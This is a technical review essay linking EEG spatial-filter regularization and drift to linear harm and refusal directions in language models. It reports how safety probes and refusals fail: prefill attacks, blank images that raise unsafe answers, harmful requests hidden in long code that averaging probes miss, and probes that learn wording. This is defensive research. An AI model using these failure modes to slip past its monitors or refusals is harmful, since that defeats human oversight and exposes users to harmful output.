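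With K = I, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. This is Tikhonov regularization, also called a ridge penalty. We can see its effect by comparing two directions of length 1, a noise direction whose second variance happens to be very small and a direction along which the classes really differ.

| | Noise direction | Real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated variances | 1 and 0.1 | 4 and 1 |
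| Plain ratio | 10 | 4 |
| Ratio with shrinkage, γ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Ratio with Tikhonov penalty, α = 1 | 0.9 | 2 |

Plain CSP ranks the noise direction first, while both forms of regularization rank the real one first, mainly by making the small denominator larger. But α = 0.1 is too weak to change the order, because the noise direction's ratio is still 5 and the real direction's is 3.6.

However, the penalty also favours directions with large variances. A real direction with variances of 0.4 and 0.1 has the same ratio of 4 as the one in the table, but with α = 1 its penalized ratio is only 0.36. As α grows, the method approaches ordinary principal component analysis of the first class, which ignores the second class. Favouring large variances could be a serious drawback for activations, where a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. The right value of α also depends on the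 units of the data, so one can't simply copy it from another study or model.

### What worked for 17 EEG subjects

Lotte and Guan compared 11 algorithms, including plain CSP, on motor-imagery recordings from 17 subjects in three public competition datasets, which used 22, 60 or 118 electrodes. They trained each method on a subject's training trials, passed the log variances to LDA, and measured accuracy on separate test trials. They chose regularization strengths by tenfold cross-validation on the training trials, except for one method that calculated its strength with a formula.

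The best methods improved on CSP by 3 to 4 percentage points in mean accuracy and by almost 10 in median accuracy. The mean is the better guide here because, with 17 subjects, the median is the ninth-highest score and can change a lot when a few people near the middle improve. Subjects who had poor results with plain CSP gained the most, while those who already did well changed little.

Tikhonov regularization and a weighted version of it performed best. The weighted version, which penalizes an electrode more if CSP gave it little weight in other subjects, had the highest mean and median accuracy by a small margin. However, only plain Tikhonov regularization was significantly better than CSP in pairwise tests. The other methods may also help, since 17 subjects is a small sample for comparing 11 methods.

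In general, penalizing the objective worked better than changing the covariance matrices. Lotte and Guan suggest that this is because a penalty acts directly on the filters, whereas shrinkage affects them only through the covariance estimates. Their search settings may also have contributed. They tried shrinkage strengths from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, but penalty strengths from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹ in powers of ten. If the best amount of regularization was small, their search could have found it only for the penalties.

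Automatic shrinkage uses Ledoit and Wolf's formula to estimate the best γ from the data. It didn't beat plain CSP on the full training sets, although an earlier study by Lotte and Guan found that it helped significantly when training data were very limited. Shrinkage helped LDA far more in the earlier brain-response example, but LDA had only about two samples per feature there, while CSP had many time points in each trial and at most 118 electrodes.

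Ledoit and Wolf's formula also sets γ to minimize the error in the covariance matrix, not the classification error. If researchers count every time point as an independent sample, the formula gives a γ near zero, because the covariance estimate would already be very good with that many independent samples. This γ doesn't account for how a person's concentration or muscle tension varies from trial to trial. Researchers could get a γ that is too small for the same reason if they applied the formula to thousands of a language model's tokens from only a few prompts.

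Cross-validation sometimes chose badly too. For a few subjects, the regularized methods did worse than plain CSP, even though cross-validation could have set the regularization to zero or almost zero. Lotte and Guan suspect that the signals changed between training and testing, so performance on held-out training trials was a poor guide to later performance. (Other penalties, which discourage filters whose output varies over time, address this problem directly.)

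Combining a covariance method with a penalty on the objective didn't help either. Every combination tested did worse than the corresponding method with only one form of regularization.

Regularized filters also looked more plausible. Plain CSP often gave large weights to electrodes far from the motor cortex, while the regularized filters were smoother and concentrated over the expected areas. This is supporting evidence, but a good filter may need a large weight on an electrode that records only noise, as in the noise-cancellation examples.

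Tikhonov-regularized CSP has since become a baseline for newer methods. *Scatter-based common spatial patterns* tested its own method against plain CSP, Tikhonov-regularized CSP and two versions that penalize changes between trials, on two datasets with four kinds of imagined movement. It reports the highest average accuracy for its own method, so the Tikhonov penalty isn't the best available method.

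Regularization is also unlikely to make CSP competitive with neural networks on larger datasets. In the 62-person dataset described earlier, CSP was 24 points less accurate than EEGNet. Even if regularization added the 3 to 4 points that Lotte and Guan found, most of that gap would remain. Regularization could still be worthwhile for someone who wants a simple, interpretable filter.

### Shrinkage in harm detectors

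*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) provides the most direct test of shrinkage for harm directions. The paper uses LDA to compute a separate harm direction at each layer, then measures how a prompt's projection onto these directions changes from layer to layer. A small classifier uses seven features of this sequence, such as how steadily the projection rises, to decide whether the prompt is harmful.

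They compared several ways of estimating and inverting the covariance matrix. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, though the paper doesn't name the model for the 100-sample column. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Covariance estimate | Full training set | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 61.3 | 52.1 |
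| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge penalty | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 79.6 |

Every kind of regularization works much better than none. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage as particularly useful when data are scarce, but in their results the fixed ridge penalty did better with 100 samples. The best choice may depend on the amount of data, as it did in EEG.

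However, sampling error is not a convincing explanation for a score as low as 61.3, when a random direction scored 77.2 in the same system. The full training set had more than 10,000 prompts, well over twice the number of coordinates, so ordinary LDA should have kept more than half of the available divergence. The unregularized result was probably so bad for another reason, such as numerical errors from inverting a matrix with some extremely small eigenvalues. Regularization would fix that too, but such errors are a different problem from overfitting.

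The difference in means, which scored 85.8, is the more useful comparison. Regularized LDA beat it by only 0.5 points on Llama and by 0.8 on each of two other models. Mohammad and Bayazıt report that differences of at least 0.5 are statistically significant, so the improvement may be real, but it is small. They didn't report the difference in means with 100 samples, which would have been a good test because a poor covariance estimate could easily eliminate or reverse the advantage.

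How much whitening helps also seems to depend on the model. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared shrinkage LDA with a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean. Both classified text embeddings from two models, with only a few labelled examples per class. Shrinkage LDA won in all 16 settings on E5-Mistral, by 7.1 points on average, but lost in all 16 on BGE-large. The number of dimensions doesn't fully explain the difference, because shrinkage LDA still gained more on E5-Mistral in all eight comparisons after its vectors were reduced to the same number of dimensions as BGE-large's. The paper's explanation is that ordinary distances between E5-Mistral vectors are a poor measure of similarity, and whitening corrects this.

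Poor covariance estimates can also make a linear method look worse than it is. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that nonlinear probes sometimes beat linear ones only for this reason, and that shrinkage closes much of the gap. Each covariance matrix in the paper's own tests has 2.4 to 4.7 million separate entries to estimate. A linear probe with shrinkage would therefore be a fairer test of Winninger's claim that refusal is nonlinear.

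### Conceptors

A conceptor is a regularized alternative to projecting activations onto a subspace. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes it as a "soft projection", because it can keep part of an activation's component along a direction instead of keeping or removing all of it. Let R be the average of xx' over a set of activations x, without subtracting their mean. The conceptor is

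C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here C is the conceptor and not a covariance matrix, and α is a setting called the *aperture*. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue σ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by

σ / (σ + α⁻²)

With α = 10, α⁻² is 0.01. A direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its component, one with σ = 0.01 keeps half, and one with σ = 0.0001 keeps about 1%. Tikhonov-regularized CSP uses the same ridge idea. But an ordinary conceptor keeps directions with high overall energy, whereas CSP finds directions where two classes differ.

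In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) computed conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression from 100 sentence pairs each. They pooled both sides of each concept, such as positive and negative sentences, into one matrix. When they steered sentiment in the smaller Gemma 2 model on 500 new prompts, conceptors raised the target score above the unsteered model's in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for either additive method. For political leaning and depression, conceptors beat the better additive method by a smaller margin of 2 to 9 points.

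The soft weighting probably doesn't explain these gains. With 200 sentences, at most 200 directions can have a nonzero weight. At α = 10, the weights added up to between 196 and 198 on the Gemma models, and between 189 and 194 on Qwen 2.5. The conceptors therefore kept nearly all of every direction in the span of the training data, at least at that setting. Because they were so close to ordinary projections, the obvious control would be an ordinary projection onto the same span. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead compared conceptors with two methods that add a vector.

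Those baselines were also rather weak. The difference-in-means baseline subtracted the average of random sentences from the average of *both* sides of the concept. For sentiment, this gives a vector that points toward emotional language in general, not toward positive or negative language. The results show that a matrix can steer better than such a vector, but not that regularization is the reason.

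Mixing the conceptor's output with the original activation led to excessively long, repetitive text in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% and 58% for the two additive methods. Replacing the activation completely steered more strongly but raised the figure to 38%, so much of the conceptor's stability seems to come from keeping part of the original activation.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) adds a contrast between classes. In models that control robots from images and instructions, it combines a conceptor for successful attempts with the complement of a conceptor for failed ones. In one task, steering raised the success rate from 7% to 60% with only one success and 14 failures to learn from. The researchers argue that the method can work with so few successes because most of the useful information comes from the failures.

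This result doesn't show that one harmful prompt would be enough to find a harm subspace. The robot repeats a single task, so directions specific to that task can still be useful, but a safety method has to work on attacks with different topics and wording. Tasks with very low success rates also have the most room to improve and would tend to do somewhat better on a second run even without steering.

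### Keeping only a few directions

Another way to regularize a subspace is to limit its number of directions. ProFS, one of the methods compared with CARE earlier, does this to make models produce less toxic text. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. ProFS takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtracts the activations within each pair. It projects out the average non-toxic activation, applies singular value decomposition to the differences, and keeps only the strongest directions, two for GPT-2 and ten for larger models. It then edits the model's weights so that certain layers no longer add anything along those directions.

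ProFS is based on the idea that toxic content produces a few strong, consistent differences, while noise spreads over many weak ones. Its theoretical error bound is proportional to the size of the noise divided by the strength of the weakest direction kept, so adding directions that are hardly stronger than noise makes the bound worse. ProFS never inverts a covariance matrix, so it avoids CSP's problem with small denominators.

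With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preferred and rejected answers, reached 36.4 with 2,000 pairs. ProFS also reduced toxicity substantially with just 50 pairs. It degraded general language modelling slightly more than DPO did, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 for DPO.

ProFS also worked almost as well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference, which doesn't affect the singular vectors. With half the pairs swapped, a plain average of the differences would shrink to about zero. The downside is that ProFS finds whatever differs most within the pairs, regardless of which sentence is labeled toxic. If the toxic sentences also varied in length or style, those differences could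 enter the subspace.

The small number of directions is probably important, but the main experiments don't include a version without that limit, so they don't show how much it reduces overfitting. They do include a version without the step that removes the average non-toxic activation. In that version, toxicity fell even further, to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, because the step protects information the model needs for ordinary text.

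The method by Xenos and colleagues described earlier also avoids an inverse, because it selects for a large difference between variances instead of a large ratio. A near-zero variance estimate for the second class therefore doesn't inflate the result. In the example with 100 dimensions and 200 samples per class, if every true variance is 1, the largest spurious difference is about 2.2, while the largest spurious ratio is about 14.

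Xenos and colleagues tested their projection more cleanly than most of the other studies, by comparing the same steering vectors with and without it. On AxBench, a collection of varied steering concepts scored from 0 to 2, the projection improved the ordinary difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models, and their own version, which measures from the average of all classes, by 0.17 to 0.19. With the number of directions fixed at 32, the projection still beat every other activation method in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the gains don't depend entirely on careful tuning.

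This is good evidence that the projection helps. But the projection removes topic and style confounds as well as random noise, and the test can't separate the two effects. Xenos and colleagues warn that their estimates can become unreliable with very little data, so avoiding an inverse reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Priors from electrode positions and vocabulary

Regularization works best when it uses prior knowledge about the problem. In EEG, researchers know where the electrodes are, and one of the penalties that Lotte and Guan tested uses this to favour filters with similar weights at neighbouring electrodes. For each pair of electrodes, it multiplies the squared difference between their weights by a factor that is close to 1 for neighbours and close to 0 for distant pairs. Two neighbours with equal weights add nothing to the penalty, while weights of 1 and −1 add about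 4.

This penalty is used because nearby neurons tend to have similar functions, so nearby electrodes should record similar signals. But that is a better argument for smooth patterns than for smooth filters. In the two-electrode examples, the filter (1, −1) worked because it subtracted noise that both electrodes shared, and the penalty would discourage that filter. This may partly explain why the spatial penalty did somewhat worse than Tikhonov regularization, although it significantly outperformed two of the covariance methods.

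Activation coordinates have no positions, so this penalty has no direct counterpart in a language model. The model's vocabulary is another source of prior knowledge. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses it to defend against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the answer for the model to continue. It compares the refusal and harm signals during the answer with those from before the attack, and strengthens the refusal signal if it has weakened.

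They build the refusal subspace without examples of harmful prompts. They start with the output vectors for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", which the model uses to calculate how likely each word is to come next. They map these vectors back to an earlier layer using the *Jacobian lens*, a matrix that estimates the average effect of a change at that layer on the final layer. Singular value decomposition reduces the results to a few directions. A similar procedure with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" gives one harm direction.

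These directions contain no sampling error from a particular set of harmful and harmless prompts. The method still needs some data, though. Estimating the Jacobian lens requires ordinary text, and Yang, Zhao and Li use 500 benign prompts to calibrate the signals. They also use 420 harmful and 100 benign prompts to choose the layers used to decide when the defence should act.

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for several alternatives to the vocabulary-based directions. The rates were measured on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, with the attacker writing the first 500 tokens of the answer.

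| Directions | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Random | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Vocabulary without the Jacobian lens | 79.9 | 2.6 | 31.9 | 13.7 |
| Difference in means | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| J-Anchor | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

J-Anchor did best on all four models. The Gemma result is weak evidence about the choice of direction, because random directions worked almost as well. On the other three models, J-Anchor beat the difference in means by 3 to 6 percentage points, though its lead was at most 1 point with a shorter prefill. The vocabulary directions were much worse without the Jacobian lens, especially on Llama, so prior knowledge helps only if one can translate it correctly into the layer being edited.

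Yang, Zhao and Li gave the difference in means a fairly generous test, since they tuned its settings using attack success with the shorter prefill on the same three benchmarks as in the main tests. But it had only one direction per layer, while J-Anchor could use several, so the number of directions might explain part of the gap.

The difference in means was also computed from 420 harmful and 500 benign prompts. A prior should help most with far fewer examples, so a better test would repeat the comparison with 10, 50 and 100 prompts per class. It could also include a weighted average of the two directions, which would be closer to how EEG researchers use priors. They usually shift an estimate toward what prior knowledge suggests is plausible, and give the data more weight as the number of trials grows.

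## What breaks when the data change after the direction is learned?

Regularization protects a filter from the noise in a small sample, but it helps much less with *non-stationarity*, where the filter has learned a real pattern and the data then change. Non-stationarity can make an EEG filter fail the next day or a harm detector fail on a new collection of prompts.

In models, harm detectors with over 98% accuracy on familiar data have missed nearly every harmful prompt in a new dataset, and adding a blank image can make a vision-language model answer requests that it would refuse as text alone. Some detectors failed because they had learned the wording of their training prompts, while others still picked up the harm signal but lost it through averaging. The usual EEG remedies, which penalize or remove unstable signals, had modest benefits even on EEG. For models, correcting a known shift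 and training on better-matched prompts look more promising.

### How EEG signals drift

Within a session, some changes, such as a blink or a loose electrode, last only a trial or two. Others build up slowly as the user tires or learns the task, or as the contact between electrodes and skin changes. Between sessions, the electrodes may be in slightly different places and the user may be in a different state of mind.

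Samek and colleagues also describe a change that can happen within one day, when the user moves from calibration to controlling a cursor. Watching the cursor adds visual activity that was absent during calibration, and users may change their strategy once they can see the results.

Filtering by frequency can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of motor imagery. *Explorative Data Analysis for Changes in Neural Activity* (Blythe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2018) notes that tired users show more activity at about 7 to 15 cycles per second, whichever movement they imagine. That range includes the mu rhythm, which motor imagery weakens.

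Suppose a filter's output has a variance of 4 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. A classifier that uses the logarithm of the variance would put its threshold at 2, halfway between them on a log scale. If fatigue then adds 2 to both variances, they become 6 and 3, which are both above the threshold. The classifier assigns every trial to class 1, and accuracy falls to 50%. The filter still separates the classes, and a new threshold of about 4.2 would restore the accuracy. Repair is harder when the filter has learned a signal unrelated to the mental state.

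### When a filter learns the cue

In many motor imagery experiments, an arrow pointing left or right tells the subject which hand to imagine moving. Subjects may involuntarily move their eyes in the arrow's direction. These movements produce electrical activity that differs between the two classes, so CSP may select it. If a later session uses spoken cues, the eye movements disappear and the filter no longer works.

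Samek and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case. Equal eye movements to the left and right would produce roughly opposite voltages with the same variance, so CSP could use them only if the movements differed in some other way, such as their size or the accompanying muscle activity.

Changing the cue does have an effect, however. Samek, Meinecke and Müller (2013), in *Transferring Subspaces Between Subjects in Brain-Computer Interfacing*, trained filters on sessions with arrow cues and tested them on sessions with spoken cues. Five people imagined moving their left hand or a foot, with 132 trials in each session. The directions whose variance changed most between sessions lay mainly over the brain areas for vision and hearing, and they looked similar in all five people.

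Their remedy uses this similarity. For each of the other subjects, they subtract the test covariance matrix from the training one and find the eigenvectors of the difference with the largest absolute eigenvalues, which are the directions whose variance changed most. They combine these directions across subjects, keep the most common ones, and add a penalty to the CSP objective large enough that the new subject's filters avoid them almost completely. The method needs no data from the new subject's test session.

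Average accuracy in the cue experiment rose from 75.7% to 78.9%. Two people gained about 7 points each, two gained less than 2, and one lost about 1. With five more people from a second dataset, where the visual cue changed, the average rose from 76.9% to 78.9% (p = 0.045).

The method helped less with changes from day to day. Average accuracy for another five people rose from 68.2% to 69.9%, and most of the gain came from one person. Day-to-day changes differed more from person to person, so the directions learned from other people were less useful.

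Most of the change in the cue experiment was in directions that carried little class information. This change can still degrade a filter's output, because a filter often depends on those directions to cancel noise. In the earlier example, electrode 1 recorded s + n, electrode 2 recorded n, and the filter (1, −1) recovered s. If electrode 2 records 2n in the next session, the same filter gives s − n, so the noise no longer cancels even though the signal is the same.

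### Penalizing change

Another approach is to prefer stable filters from the start. In their later work on divergences, Samek and colleagues maximize

(1 − λ) × (divergence between the classes) − λ × (change)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary CSP. For change within a session, the second term is the average KL divergence between each trial, or short run of trials, and its class average.

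Suppose filter A has an average variance of 4 in class 1 and 1 in class 2, but its class 1 variance alternates between 1 and 7 from trial to trial. Filter B has variances of 3 and 1 in every trial. The class divergence is 1.125 for A and 0.667 for B, so CSP ranks A higher. The change term is about 0.103 for A and zero for B. With λ = 0.5, A still scores higher, at 0.51 to B's 0.33. With λ = 0.9, B scores higher, at 0.07 to A's 0.02, so the penalty has to be quite strong to outweigh a moderate difference between the classes.

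In the test, 80 people who had never used a brain-computer interface each completed 75 calibration trials per class and then 300 trials of controlling a cursor, all on the same day. Penalizing change within the calibration session reduced errors compared with CSP (p = 0.048) when the method chose filters one at a time, but not when it optimized them all together. The joint version also penalized changes in the correlations between filter outputs, which the classifier did not use.

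The p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence because it comes from a one-sided test and would not be significant after correcting for testing both versions. The successful version also tuned the type of divergence for each person, so the result may depend on which penalty was used as well as on having one.

A similar penalty, again estimated from other people's data, was used for the change between calibration and cursor control. As λ increased, the two sets of features became steadily more alike, but the reduction in errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), so making the data more stable may not make the classifier much more accurate.

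### When the unstable signal is the one you want

The most drastic remedy is to remove the least stable directions before running CSP on the rest. Samek and colleagues tested this method on the same 80 people. Errors tended to rise as they removed more directions, but the effect varied widely from person to person. One person's error rate fell from 40% to 18%, while another's rose from 9.3% to 18.3%.

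Maps of the removed activity suggest why. For the person who improved, the method had removed activity unrelated to motor imagery, near the side of the head. For the person who got worse, it had removed activity over the left motor cortex, where imagining a right-hand movement should have an effect. The first step selects activity by stability alone, so it doesn't separate task-related activity from unrelated activity.

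A simulation shows the same problem more clearly. Only one of ten sources differed between the classes, and its variance also changed randomly from trial to trial. After the two-step method removed even one direction, its filter was typically more than 50° from the correct one. Penalizing change and maximizing the class difference at the same time avoids this, provided the penalty isn't too strong.

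A useful signal may be unstable because the user is learning. If someone gets better at imagining a left-hand movement, the brain activity for that movement changes, while the activity for other movements may not. Blythe and colleagues try to separate such changes from background drift from causes such as fatigue. They divide the recording into blocks, each with equal numbers of every kind of trial, and look for directions along which the signal changes from block to block. Background drift affects every kind of trial, so it remains in the block averages, while changes specific to one kind partly cancel. They cancel more when there are more kinds of trial, so the cancellation should be weakest in an experiment with only two.

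Refusal directions pose a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong. A penalty on change between ordinary and jailbroken prompts would therefore favour the harm direction and reject the refusal direction. That would be sensible for a detector, but a defence that restores refusals may need the refusal direction because the attack changes it. This is an inference, since none of these studies applied a stationarity penalty to a language model.

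### Realigning a new session

Instead of looking for stable filters, one can transform each session so that the old filter fits again. Euclidean alignment does this by giving every session the same average covariance. Let R be the average of the trial covariance matrices in one session. The method transforms each trial X by

X → R^(−1/2) X

which makes the session's average covariance the identity matrix. It needs no class labels. If all voltages double in the second session, R becomes four times as large and R^(−1/2) half as large, so the two changes cancel.

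Alignment can't undo every change. It makes each session's average covariance the identity matrix, which a rotation leaves unchanged. So if the way sources mix into the electrodes changes, the aligned sessions may still differ by a rotation. Alignment also assumes that the proportions of the classes stay about the same. For example, if class 1 has a variance of 4, class 2 has a variance of 1, and the two are equally common, the average is 2.5. Alignment divides by that average, which gives variances of 1.6 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. If a new session contains only class 2, its average variance is 1, and alignment leaves it there. Because 1 is above the threshold, the classifier gets every trial wrong.

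The second problem could be serious for harm detectors. The simplest counterpart for activations would subtract the average of each new batch of prompts. If the batch is all attacks, this removes the difference in means that the detector needs. Ordinary traffic is a safer reference because nearly all of it is harmless. Comparing the *same* request before and after the change is safer still, and is possible when the change is an added image.

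### What an image does to the activations

For a language model, the equivalent of a new brain-computer interface session is a change in input, such as a longer conversation or an added image. An added image is among the easiest changes to study because researchers can leave the request unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model instead. The harm signal largely persisted after fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so a harm detector might remain more reliable than a refusal detector.

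In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests paired with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests when given alone and 61.5% when given with their images. A blank image raised the rate almost as much, to 56.9%, so the content of the images can't explain most of the increase. In a two-dimensional plot of the final layer's activations, inputs with and without images formed separate groups.

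Their correction, CMRM, runs the request as text alone and again with a meaningless image. If t and b are the two activations, it changes the activation x for the real input by

x → x + α(t − b)

Since t and b come from the same request, the harmful content should largely cancel, leaving the effect of having an image. CMRM makes this change at the last token in every layer, usually with α = 1. (The paper's final formula subtracts t − b, but its own derivation adds it. Subtracting would push the activation further from text, so this is probably a misprint.)

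The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-7B's answers on VLSafe that are unsafe. The shared correction uses one vector per layer for all requests, and the individual correction computes a new vector for each request.

| Image | No correction | Shared vector | Individual vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 |
| Blank | 56.87 | 3.60 | 1.24 |
| Original with noise | 57.21 | 3.15 | 1.46 |

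These reductions make the model nearly as safe as it is with text alone. For individual vectors, the original images are a fairer test than blank ones, because if CMRM also uses a blank image as its reference, then x = b and the correction just restores the text-only activation. A shared vector from VLSafe also reduced unsafe answers from 21.5% to 6.1% on a separate set of jailbreak prompts with images, which is good evidence that much of the shift is common to different requests.

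With the individual vectors, ordinary performance fell by only about 2 points on each of two tests, but neither test measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. Both safety datasets put the harmful request in the text. If an attacker writes it inside the image instead, the text-only version of the prompt may look harmless, and moving the activation toward that version's activation might not trigger a refusal.

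*VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a blank image makes LLaVA less safe, though the effect was smaller. On 100 harmful instructions, attack success rose from 15% with text alone to 34% with a blank image, and the paper's defence reduced it to 6%.

This defence probably works by pushing the model toward refusal in general, rather than by correcting the image's effect. It finds directions that separate 64 harmful from 64 harmless text prompts in the underlying language model, and strengthens the activation along them when an input looks harmful. The paper also describes projecting the same directions out of the activations to reduce the image's influence, but that would remove the harm signal the defence needs. The defence also lowered attack success from 15% to 4% on text alone, where there is no image effect to correct. The paper's main results cover only harmful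 prompts, so they don't show how often the defence refuses harmless ones.

### Long inputs and a deployed detector

A detector can also fail when the direction it uses is still good. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its results informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

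They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations, then tested them on several kinds of new data. For the long attacks, they hid harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The red-team prompts disguised attacks as part of a story. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector missed, with false alarms on the harmless long prompts in the last column.

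| Detector | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Red team | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
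| Sliding-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The first two rows are the most informative for harm directions. Both probes learn a direction by averaging the scores of all tokens in each training prompt. At test time, the first probe averages again, while the second takes a moving average along the prompt and keeps the highest value. The first missed 99.1% of long attacks and the second missed 1.7%. So the direction still picked up the harmful request, but averaging over the whole prompt diluted the signal.

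Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the average score is 2, which is clearly positive. If it has 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no harmful tokens.

Taking the highest value avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, the false alarm rate would be 0.02% for 200 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The moving-average probe did produce many more false alarms, flagging 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Its low miss rate on multi-turn attacks is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

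The sliding-window probe uses learned weights to average the scores within each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest average. It handled long inputs almost as well as an attention probe trained on them, while avoiding a 22-fold increase in training cost.

But no probe in the table solved every problem. The sliding-window probe missed 42% of the red-team prompts and 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine a probe with a language model, which checks only the prompts where the probe's result is uncertain. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

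### Probes that learned the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the closest counterpart to the eye-movement problem. They trained probes on the final token's activation to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was at least 98.8% for all seven models in the main comparison. They then tested the probes on two new collections of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, and a new harmless collection, Dolly.

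Detection rates fell sharply when the data changed. For example, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, and a probe for Gemma 3 27B detected 0% and 1%. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the Gemma result, because the same probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a higher rate than for the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

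Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original task, so the training data could be separated without understanding harm.

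The evidence that the probes relied on wording is strong, though a further test is less convincing. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of the harmful prompts' usual phrasing. But these probes also tended to call harmful prompts harmless when they came from an unfamiliar collection, so they might call prompts in any unfamiliar style harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would help to distinguish the two explanations.

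Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, but their experiments don't establish this. A classifier is likely to rely on wording if wording separates its training classes almost perfectly. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, accuracy was at least 96.5%, so those models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer's difference in means also worked well on three collections that weren't used for training. The choice of training prompts may therefore be a bigger problem than using a linear direction.

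### Matched contrast sets

A small example reproduces both failures. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures harm and the second measures a style of wording. The harmful training prompts are at (2, 3) and the harmless ones are at (0, 0), so the difference in means is also (2, 3). If each prompt's score is its dot product with this direction, the harmful prompts score 13, the harmless ones score 0, and the threshold is the midpoint, 6.5.

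| New prompt | Activation | Score with confound | Score after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, new style | (2, 0) | 4, missed | 4, caught |
| Harmless, old style | (0, 3) | 9, false alarm | 0, passed |

In the last column, the harmless training prompts have the same style as the harmful ones and lie at (0, 3). The difference in means is then (2, 0), and the threshold is 2. Matching the styles removes style from the direction, so the detector classifies both new prompts correctly.

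Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites could serve as this kind of matched set, as well as exposing a bad probe. Researchers could train a new probe on the original prompts and their rewrites, then test it on other collections. They would need to check the rewrites first, since "How to make a bread" is odd English and a probe could learn to detect the odd wording instead of the harm. The EEG equivalent is to vary the cue independently of the imagined movement, for example by using a central letter instead of an arrow.

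A direction meant to isolate harm should be learned from requests that differ in harmfulness but share their wording, topic and length. A direction meant to isolate refusal should be learned from harmful requests alone, by comparing those the model refuses with those it complies with.

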